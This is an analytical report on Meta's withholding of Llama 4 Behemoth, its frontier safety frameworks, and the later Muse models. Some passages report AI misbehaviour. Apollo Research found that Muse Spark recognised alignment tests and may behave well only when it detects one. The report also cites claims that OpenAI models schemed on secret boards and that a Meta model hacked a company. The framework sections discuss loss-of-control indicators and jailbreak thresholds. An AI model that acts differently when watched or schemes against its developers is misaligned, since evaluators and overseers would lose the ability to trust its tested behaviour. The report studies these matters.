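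Later reporting also fits the commercial reading better. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) described a shift towards a paid model, which Meta might keep closed to control it and sell access. The following April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Wang had indicated some of the largest new models would stay proprietary, and suggested that Meta was closing models where it believed size gave it a competitive edge. But these plans took shape months after the letter, and Meta could have found a commercial use for a policy it first adopted for other reasons.

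Safety and profit could both have favoured closed models in July 2025, and Zuckerberg may have believed everything he wrote. But he would hardly have needed either argument to justify withholding Behemoth, since the reported doubts about its performance predated his letter by at least ten weeks. According to Notebookcheck's *Meta splits its superintelligence labs into four units amid a strategy reboot*, Meta's leaders had abandoned Behemoth by August but were still debating whether the next flagship should be closed, and had looked at licensing other companies' models.

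## Whether Meta's safety framework could have stopped Behemoth's release

Meta had written rules for handling a dangerous model before it announced Behemoth. It published version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) on 3 February 2025, two months before the announcement. In April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel had urged Zuckerberg to adopt such a document. At a summit in Seoul the following month, Meta and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which obliged Meta to identify the risks it would consider intolerable.

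### What the framework covered

Meta's framework covered only catastrophic harms from its most advanced models, and each harm had to meet four criteria. There had to be a plausible path to it, at least part of which testers could simulate. Its effects had to be devastating and large in scale. It had to be new, meaning nobody could already cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. Finally, its effects had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

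Meta listed six such outcomes. The three in cybersecurity were a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and use of serious software flaws before anyone could fix them, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The other three concerned chemical and biological weapons. People with little skill might obtain known weapons of medium impact, and skilled groups might obtain high-impact biological weapons or develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

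For each catastrophic outcome, Meta described at least one threat scenario, which is an essential step toward that outcome. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. To help them do this, a model would need abilities such as setting out a complete procedure and interpreting images or data from an experiment.

The week Meta published the framework, the Center for AI Policy objected that it covered only misuse and ignored the risks of AI agents. That was fair, since Meta mentioned deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable. If the "novel safety concerns" in Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter included losing control of an AI system, the framework had no threshold for that yet.

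### Three levels of risk

| Level | What Meta finds | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Releases it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | The model provides significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario | Does not release it, limits access to a core research team, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
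| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development and limits access to a small number of experts |

Meta described "significant uplift" as a significant improvement in performance on the key tasks needed for a catastrophic outcome. This is close to circular, and Meta gave no numerical threshold. It said the science of testing was not robust enough for definitive measures, so experts would assess the evidence and senior managers would approve the conclusion.

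Meta was more precise about "uniquely enable". A model meets this test if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Suppose 20 teams of novices attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help, and another 20 attempt it without the model. If both groups get equally far, the risk is moderate. If the teams with the model complete many more of the difficult steps but none finishes, the risk is probably high. If several of them finish and no team without the model does, the risk may be critical.

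The Center for AI Policy asked what "uniquely" would mean if another model could also enable the attack. Under Meta's definition, neither model would seem to count as critical, because an attacker could use the other one. This strict form of marginal risk could let two developers each excuse a dangerous model by pointing to the other's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to competitors in a way that could weaken standards across the industry. Meta dropped the "uniquely" wording in its 2026 revision, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, where the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. The revision also covers loss of control.

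The Center was only partly right to complain that a model had to possess all the abilities a scenario required before it crossed a threshold. Meta used that test in its first round of evaluations, to decide whether to investigate further, but a model could reach the high level by helping with key tasks. Still, a model that was excellent at one dangerous step and poor at the others might pass the first round, and Meta would then never do the further study that would reveal the problem.

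Even a critical rating could change. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe, such as a later step that the attackers still could not manage. If it found one, it would add that step to the framework as a new scenario and retest the model, which could lower the rating to high. The logic is sound, but it allowed Meta to revise its own standard after seeing the result.

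### Who decides, and how benefits count

Meta's research or product teams would review the risk that remained after safeguards, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". A leadership team would then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or improvements, or approve the release. Meta did not say who sat on this team or whether anyone could veto its decision.

The three options did not include outright rejection, so a refusal on safety grounds might have looked from outside like a series of delays while engineers worked on improvements. Behemoth's history fits that description, but The Wall Street Journal's sources said the engineers were struggling to make the model more capable. The sources did not mention making it safer.

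Meta also promised to consider the benefits of models below the critical risk level when deciding how to develop and release them. It offered no formula for this, because benefits such as faster scientific research are hard to measure and people disagree about their importance. Read literally, the promise applied to high-risk models too, although Meta ruled out releasing those. Meta most likely meant that benefits would influence which safeguards it chose and how widely it released a moderate-risk model, but they could not have been a reason to withhold one.

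### Applying the rules to Behemoth

The framework may not have applied to Behemoth. Meta wrote in the introduction that the framework covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but in the glossary it included only models that exceed them. On the scores Meta published in April 2025, Behemoth led several rivals that did not reason in steps but trailed OpenAI's o1, so it arguably met only the introduction's definition.

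However, Meta had to make this judgement early. When it planned a model, it would compare the expected abilities, uses and computing needs with those of existing models, and use the closest matches to guide which tests to run. At that stage Meta wanted Llama 4 to lead the industry, and Behemoth was the largest model in the family, so it would have been strange not to plan it as a frontier model. Even if Behemoth later fell short of expectations, the framework might still have applied to it.

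If the framework covered Behemoth, Meta should have tested an early version for the abilities in the framework's threat scenarios. If the model fell short of those abilities, training would continue. If the results were worrying, Meta would test further, possibly with an uplift study, and it would typically repeat the tests as training neared its end. Behemoth was far enough along in April for Meta to publish its benchmark scores, and the Times reported in July that training had finished. If Meta followed its procedure, it has internal safety results for Behemoth and a risk assessment that records what kind of release it had planned.

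If Meta had found significant uplift in any of the six areas, it could not have released Behemoth until it reduced the risk. But the weaker Behemoth was, the less likely Meta was to find such uplift. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison between people using the new model and people with only existing resources, including other AI models. By the summer of 2025, the second group could have used Maverick or DeepSeek R1, both free to download. Behemoth's published lead over both in graduate-level science was small.

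General benchmarks are an imperfect guide to a model's risks, because a model that is ordinary in most respects can be unusually good at something dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, stood out in one of Meta's 2024 cyber tests but not in the others. Behemoth could likewise have been unusually good at, say, diagnosing failed experiments. Nothing in the public record suggests that it was, and the accounts of its weaknesses make a safety block less likely but don't rule it out.

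Meta also wrote that it would judge whether a model's risks stayed within its thresholds under the planned form of release. Meta could rely on filters and monitoring only if it ran the model itself, so the same model might be moderate-risk as a paid service and high-risk as a download.

A result like that would have stopped Meta from publishing Behemoth's weights but not from selling access to the model, and Meta did neither. Safety could explain both decisions only if the risk stayed high even with Meta's own filters in place, or if Meta decided that a closed version was not worth the effort. The second explanation would also depend on cost or quality.

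Meta's tests might also have missed a risk specific to open weights. Meta wrote that it would try to account for the tools and software an attacker might add to a model, and that it might consider costs and the attacker's access to equipment. It did not commit to testing a version retrained to cause harm. A moderate risk rating would therefore have been less reassuring if Meta released Behemoth's weights than if it offered the model as a service under its own control.

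### What Meta published about Llama 4's risks

Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the model card for Scout and Maverick, identifies three "critical risks": child safety, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. It does not mention Behemoth.

For cyberattacks, Meta worked out which abilities an attacker would need and built challenges to test for them. It tested whether the models could automate attacks, find and exploit vulnerabilities, and automate harmful workflows. These abilities correspond roughly to the framework's three cyber outcomes. Meta concluded that Llama 4 models did not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". The wording suggests that Meta was applying the framework, though the model card does not name it or assign the models a risk level.

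Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it did not report the result. Under the framework, releasing the models implies that Meta judged the risk moderate. Meta had disclosed more about Llama 3.1 405B, describing the uplift study and stating its conclusion.

*Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found that Meta had not disclosed the methods or scope of its biological and chemical tests. Google, by contrast, had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro remained below its warning level for biological and chemical weapons but had crossed one for cyberattacks, so readers could tell how close that model was to a threshold.

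The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, credited Meta with publishing its risk thresholds and listing the risks it considered, but not with disclosing the results of risk evaluations or naming any outside organisation that had tested Llama 4 before release.

These gaps concern models that Meta did release, and the framework required even less for a model it kept back. In a passage about the benefits of openness, Meta wrote that it planned to continue sharing information through model cards and research papers. But neither the section on testing and safeguards nor the instructions for high-risk and critical models required Meta to publish anything. Meta could have rated Behemoth high-risk, restricted access and started work on safeguards without announcing any of this. It could also have rated the model moderate-risk and lost interest in it.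 The public record would look much the same in both cases, so Meta's silence is weak evidence for either.

In January 2026, *The Llama 4 Herd: Architecture, Training, Evaluation, and Deployment Notes*, an independent survey of public documents on the Llama 4 models, still described Behemoth as a preview of a model in training. None of the Meta documents discussed here links the decision to withhold Behemoth to a risk threshold.

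### How outsiders rated the framework

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth with 21 per cent, behind Anthropic (34 per cent), OpenAI (33 per cent) and the Emirati company G42 (24 per cent), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. Meta did best of all at describing how a model might lead to disaster. It scored only 15 per cent for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

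These scores measure companies' written promises. Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether the promised procedures were any good or whether the companies followed them. That helps explain why Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in their ranking, while AI Lab Watch, which also considered companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute also assesses more than companies' written rules. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published the month Meta reportedly stopped testing Behemoth, gave Meta a D overall and a D+ for its safety framework. Google DeepMind and xAI also received a D+ for their frameworks. In its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) that December, the institute called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and the only one with thresholds based on outcomes. But it considered the trigger for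 safeguards too high and found it unclear who had the authority to decide. Meta ranked sixth of eight companies overall, according to Fortune (2025).

The objection to the trigger is the most relevant to Behemoth. Only an exceptional model could cross the threshold, so it was unlikely to stop the release of Behemoth, which was disappointing. Meta defended its approach in the framework, arguing that a dangerous-sounding ability does not by itself show that a model could cause a catastrophe, and that restrictions based on ability alone would hold back useful models. That is reasonable, but it makes the quality of the tests crucial, and Meta published little about them.

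The Center for AI Policy also pointed out that no US law required Meta to follow its own rules. California has since passed one, SB 53, which sets fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own framework. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Meta and its main rivals still had "weak teeth".

### How OpenAI held back GPT-2

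In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing safety concerns. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of Behemoth's size, and wrote unusually coherent paragraphs for its time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was releasing only a much smaller version because people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse.

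OpenAI then released the four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, which it called a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and its reasons for withholding the rest |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, to help others study detection |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
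| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to larger versions and watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people had discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding. It acknowledged that such monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

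In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, but that a finding by one of its partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change that plan. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had already replicated GPT-2.

The evidence in November was mixed. People gave text from the full GPT-2 model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI decided that the small increase in credibility favoured release. By the same reasoning,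 a Behemoth that barely improved on Maverick would have been fairly safe to publish.

Many people thought OpenAI had been wrong to withhold GPT-2, or had done it badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained in February 2019 that the company had listed risks without rigorously assessing them and had given journalists access before independent researchers. It also noted that OpenAI had set no date for a full release. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued that fake text loses much of its power once the public knows how easy it is to make, as happened with edited photographs. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended the decision, arguing that photo editing had never made fakes as easy to produce as the language model would.

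Zhang made an exception for technologies that cause physical destruction, such as biological weapons, which he thought nobody should make easily accessible. So although he was a prominent critic of OpenAI's decision, he might have supported Meta if it had withheld Behemoth because of a biological risk.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it named the harms it feared, and it later published evidence about them. When Meta announced Behemoth, it named no harms, outside testers or safety conditions for a later release. Releasing Scout and Maverick first resembled a staged release, but Meta did not present them as a way to learn whether Behemoth would be safe. It could have done so, since its framework lists staged release as a possible safeguard.

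The comparison with GPT-2 is limited because OpenAI wanted to start a public debate about when to publish AI research, which gave it a reason to explain itself that Meta may not have shared. After years of arguing for openness, Meta might have preferred to keep a safety problem private. But by May 2025 the press was describing Behemoth as a disappointment, and it would have been more flattering for Meta to say it was holding the model back because it was too capable. When OpenAI finally released GPT-2 in full, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) showed how withholding the model had made it sound powerful.

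## April 2026: Muse Spark is released closed, under a revised safety framework

The first flagship model from Meta Superintelligence Labs was also delayed. News outlets reported in December 2025 that Meta was building a text model code-named Avocado and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. On 12 March, The New York Times reported that Meta had postponed the launch from that month to at least May. Reuters, citing its own source, reported that Avocado's performance fell between that of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.

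The Times' sources similarly said that Avocado did better than Meta's previous model and Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3.0, which had come out in November, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* listed Avocado's weak points as logical reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's products but had not decided whether to do so. A spokesperson told Reuters that the next model "will be good, but more importantly, show the rapid trajectory we're on".

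As with Behemoth, unnamed sources described disappointing internal tests and a delayed release. But Meta released Avocado on 8 April, less than four weeks after the report and ahead of the new target. Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team* confirmed that Avocado was the model now called Muse Spark. Meta was evidently willing to release a model that trailed the best rivals. The sources agreed that Avocado beat its predecessor, whereas staff had doubted that Behemoth was much of an advance on earlier Llama models, which may be why Meta released Avocado but not Behemoth.

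### A small model, kept closed

By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark performed close to its rivals. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it scored 89.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3), GPT-5.4 (92.8) and Claude Opus 4.6 (92.7). Behemoth had scored 73.7 on the same test a year earlier. Muse Spark led all three rivals on HealthBench Hard, a test of answers to health questions. After the controversy over Llama 4's scores, Kahn wanted independent experts to confirm the results.

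The new lab had deliberately started small. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a technical post by Meta, describes fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates computation to performance, to a series of small models. Meta concluded that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. It planned to check each generation this way before training a larger one, a discipline SemiAnalysis thought the Behemoth team had lacked. If the efficiency claim is right, Meta had little reason to return to Behemoth, which by the usual rule of thumb took roughly 20 times as much computation to train as Maverick, for slightly better published scores.

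Muse Spark went straight into the Meta AI app and website, with WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's glasses to follow. Outside developers got only a private API preview, which Meta's newsroom post *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered to "select partners". Kahn pointed out that this made the model more proprietary than the paid models from Meta's rivals, which any customer could use. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy.

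Meta did not explain the switch to a closed release in either post. In the newsroom post it wrote only, "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Wang put it more firmly, speaking of "plans to open-source future versions" in a statement that crypto.news quoted. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, also more firmly, wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* reproduces a passage in which Axios reported that Meta planned to open a version of Muse Spark itself.

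Zuckerberg's worry about helping competitors fits Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed better than his July 2025 remark to investors that some models were too big for most people to use. Size cannot be the reason, since Meta called Muse Spark "small and fast by design". Meta also described the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products" and was already adding a shopping mode that drew on posts from its social networks. A few days before the launch, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that Meta would begin with closed models to manage safety risks and protect the models' specifications. Meta gave neither reason in its announcement.

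### What changed in the safety framework

Meta published version 2 of its safety framework on the same day, under the new name Advanced AI Scaling Framework. These are the main differences from version 1.1:

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Action at high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
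| Action at critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
| Public report | None required | One for each closed or open frontier release |

Meta defines a model that substantially contributes to an outcome as "a material factor" in it, and one that uniquely enables the outcome as "an essential controlling factor". Substantial contribution, the new test, is easier to meet. It also weakens the argument that a rival's model is just as dangerous, because in the cyber scenarios Meta now compares an attack's cost with what would be feasible without any frontier AI. Meta has not ruled out that argument entirely, since it still lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models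 and kept "uniquely enable" for one of the two routes to a critical rating. The other route covers a model that could contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still developing it.

The prescribed actions look more lenient. At the high risk level, the difference is partly wording, since version 1.1 also let Meta release a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The change at the critical level is more substantial, because Meta used to promise to stop development and now may continue if "catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", which it does not define. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

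Meta first rates a model without its safeguards. If the rating is high, engineers add safeguards and try to defeat them. Meta may then deploy the model if the remaining risk is moderate or lower. The chief AI officer has to approve. Critics had complained that version 1.1 didn't make clear who held this authority. The revised framework does, but the chief AI officer is Wang, who also runs the division that builds the models.

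Version 2 sets numerical thresholds, which version 1.1 did not. For biological weapons, Meta gives the example of BioTIER, a set of requests whose answers could help someone make such a weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use known tricks to get round its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to six in ten of those requests and still pass, although Meta says it may set a higher bar for more capable models.

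To test a model's hacking ability, Meta first gives it ten attempts at each of several simple exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. This threshold is fairly strict, because a model that succeeds on only about 13 per cent of attempts has a 75 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. A model that reaches 75 per cent in any category gets a provisional high rating until Meta has tried it on harder tasks, such as taking over a company-sized network without setting off an alarm.

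The revised framework covers loss of control, a subject whose absence the Center for AI Policy had complained about in 2025. Meta defines loss of control as when people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta looks for the failure of two controls, the ability to test a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards, rather than listing the disasters that might follow. One early warning sign is a model that consistently completes software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is a model that can carry out a hidden side task without doing its main job noticeably worse. Either sign leads to more realistic tests.

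In version 1.1, Meta had not committed to testing models retrained to cause harm, a weakness that matters especially for open weights. Under version 2, if Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it will train the model further in the dangerous subject and measure how capable it becomes. It will also assume that attackers can retrain the model, whereas for a closed model it assumes they can only send requests.

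### What Meta owes the public for a model it never releases

Meta promises to publish a preparedness report "in a timely manner" for each frontier model it releases, whether closed or open. The report must give the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for deployment in each risk area, though Meta may redact trade secrets. Meta must update the report promptly if circumstances change enough to alter the assessment, and it gives the example of a model that moves from closed to open. Without this requirement, a company could publish reassuring results for a well-guarded service and rely on them later when it releases the weights.

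Announcing a model does not trigger any of these requirements. Meta lists five kinds of deployment, from internal use to an open release, and publishing benchmark scores is not one of them. If Meta previewed another model like Behemoth and then shelved it, it would not have to publish a report, though it reserves the right to publish one whenever it thinks fit. The same applies if it used the model privately to help train other models. Meta does say it will regularly assess the catastrophic risks of its internal models and give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate", so regulators might receive information that the public does not.

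Version 2 covers frontier models, which Meta now defines as those that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train or are reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. Behemoth would fall short of the first threshold even on the highest estimate of its training computation. It would probably have met the second criterion, because Meta expected it to outperform all the company's other models. Meta would then have had to test Behemoth but could still have kept the results private.

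### What Meta found when it tested Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model to get a preparedness report. Meta tested it with and without safeguards, and summarised the results in its technical post and in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta concluded that the model was "within safe margins" in every frontier risk area it measured, "given its deployment context".

That qualification matters most for chemical and biological weapons, where Meta's evidence was that Muse Spark reliably refused to help. Meta attributed this to filtered training data, safety-focused post-training and guardrails around the model. Kahn reported that Muse Spark refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests on one bioweapons benchmark. This is far above the 80 per cent that Meta gives as its example for BioTIER, though the two figures may refer to different tests.

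For cybersecurity and loss of control, Meta instead argued from its finding that Muse Spark lacked the "autonomous capability or hazardous tendencies" that its threat scenarios require. A lack of ability is a better reason for publishing weights than refusal training, because an attacker can easily remove the refusals but would have to build the missing ability. Of the three protections against biological misuse, only the data filtering would probably still work in a downloaded copy. Meta also wrote that no evaluation is exhaustive, so it monitors live traffic for problems its tests missed, which it could not do for copies on other people's machines.

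Apollo Research, an outside laboratory that tests models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. The model often called test scenarios "alignment traps" and gave the fact that it was being tested as a reason to act honestly. A model that behaves well for this reason may behave worse when it doesn't detect a test.

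Meta found initial evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests. It said that none of those tests concerned dangerous abilities or tendencies relevant to the launch decision, and that the finding was "not a blocking concern for release". This is reasonable for biology, where the main questions are what the model knows and whether its safeguards hold. It is less convincing for loss of control, because Meta's case there rested partly on an absence of hazardous tendencies, and a model that recognises tests could conceal such tendencies. Meta's new framework lists evaluation awareness among the abilities that could make testing unreliable. But Meta expects the risk of losing control to be similar for any kind of deployment, so the finding gave it no particular reason to prefer a closed release.

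Meta's scientists also ran PropensityBench, which puts a model in high-stakes scenarios, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Researchers at the university had developed the test with Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, so it was not a fully independent check. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in June, separately assessed a slower mode in which several copies of the model reason in parallel, and kept the same risk ratings.

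### Wang's explanation

In its launch posts, Meta did not cite any of these findings as a reason to keep the weights private. Wang later did so on Bloomberg Tech, saying that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological ones. TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* summarised him as saying that Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release, and that other laboratories were facing the same problem.

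This is much more specific than Zuckerberg's July 2025 warning about superintelligence, because it concerns a particular model and a particular kind of test. It is also consistent with the launch posts, in which Meta relied on safeguards for biological risk and on the model's lack of ability in other risk areas. A report before the launch had also said that safety was one motive for starting with closed models.

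There are still reasons for caution. Wang's quoted words describe an early stage of training, and the link to the release decision comes from the article's summary. His explanation also seems to have come at least five weeks after the launch, because Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast episode of 13 May, was billed as the first time he had spoken about the model. And a danger that arises only when people can remove the safeguards does not explain why Meta offered the API to so few customers. Meta's wish to build the model into its own products explains that better.

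We can infer little about Behemoth from Wang's account, because Behemoth was much weaker at graduate-level science and came from another team. But the account shows that Meta's leaders were willing to cite a biological risk in public when they had found one, so their silence about any such risk in Behemoth is slightly stronger evidence that they had found none.

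## August to October 2026: Meta opens Muse Spark and keeps Muse Wonder closed

Four months after launching Muse Spark as a closed model, Meta began publishing weights again. On 10 August 2026, it released a small open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, an update of its main model. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day that returned to many of the arguments in his 2024 letter. Meta released the Muse Spark 1.2 weights in October, three days after launching Muse Wonder, a stronger model whose weights it kept private.

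### A small open model and a larger promise

Muse Glimmer is a dense model with 30 billion parameters. A model of that size would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta reduced this to under 20 gigabytes, mainly by storing each weight in four bits, so Glimmer can run on one consumer graphics card. To save time, a smaller "drafter" model predicts the next stretch of text and Glimmer checks it. In Meta's tests, Glimmer beat two free models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

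Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model with few conditions. Meta gave away little, because developers could already download models about as good. Glimmer also took the place of "Little Llama", which Zuckerberg had promised in 2025 as a model small enough to run on a laptop.

The promise about Muse Spark 1.2 was more significant. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described the model as the most advanced Meta had on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open a version "in coming weeks". Meta took more than nine weeks, and by then it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the model it opened was no longer its best.

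Nolan thought Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to compete with Chinese open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) also suggested that Meta was trying to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had asked the US government for help against competitors that distil their models on a large scale.

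### Zuckerberg's new argument about risk

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that the greatest danger from superintelligence is that a few people or institutions might control it. He wrote that no single system could be good for everyone because people's values conflict. He thought it safer to give everybody a powerful AI and let them keep one another in check. For example, someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if both sides had one, he expected the courts to be fairer than they are now.

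On misuse, he repeated his 2024 argument that defenders have more computing power than criminals, and added that defenders will sometimes also have more advanced models. In cybersecurity, he expected widely available AI to help people fix the many small systems that nobody defends well today. As an example, he said Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident.

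Zuckerberg was less confident about biological and chemical weapons, and called for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He pointed out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful cases began to appear. He also wanted governments to control dangerous materials and to approve new treatments faster.

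The historical argument is weak, because making such compounds has usually taken expertise, and the worry is that AI might supply it. Waiting for harmful cases is also a poor plan for open weights, because Meta could not withdraw the model that caused them. Controls on materials are his best answer, because they would work whichever model an attacker used, including one that Meta never released.

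In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg cited "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta must be careful about what it opened. In the new essay, he urged people to be "extremely careful" about restricting what individuals can do with AI, arguing that restrictions concentrate power. He acknowledged that releasing capable models carries risks but did not explain whether the earlier concerns had been resolved.

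Most of Zuckerberg's argument is about access, which a company can provide without publishing weights. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A paid service or a free app would also avoid that. He supported open weights more specifically as a check on centralisation and a way for the United States to lead in a part of the market where Chinese laboratories were strong. But he promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

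Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question was whether anyone could control the systems. It cited revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

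Zuckerberg did discuss the risk of losing control of AI, and he wanted many agents with different goals, built by several laboratories, so that no single system could dominate. He also argued that billions of people would let agents handle their private affairs only if the problem of aligning AI with individuals had already been solved, because people would not hand those affairs to agents they distrusted. But people often adopt a useful product before they have good reason to trust it. An agent might also behave well only when it expects someone to be checking, a possibility that Apollo Research's tests of Muse Spark had raised in April.

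In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agreed with the essay on open models but did not trust Meta to deliver them. He wrote that Facebook had sued people who tried to build on top of it and had done more than any other company to close off the open web. He thought Zuckerberg became concerned about the dangers of concentrated power at about the time Meta started losing the AI race. Masnick's suspicion is reasonable, because a company that favours openness when it is behind may lose interest if it catches up.

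### What the board would decide

Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta would therefore have its "independent board of directors" approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This is Meta's existing corporate board, not a new panel of safety experts.

Under the April framework, Wang approved high-risk models that his own division had built, so a review by directors outside it would be an improvement. But Zuckerberg did not say whether the review would come before the release, whether the directors could block a model, or whether Meta would publish their findings. He also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, and directors who depend on his votes for their seats may find it hard to refuse him.

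The board's powers concern models that Meta wants to release. If the arrangement had existed in 2025, the directors would have had nothing to review once Meta shelved Behemoth, and they could not have made Meta publish it.

Two months later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, its first large open model since Llama 4. Meta did not mention the board in its announcement, so readers could not tell whether the directors had reviewed the model.

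### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and can process up to a million tokens at once. Seven companies offered it as an online service from the first day, and developers could download the weights from Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

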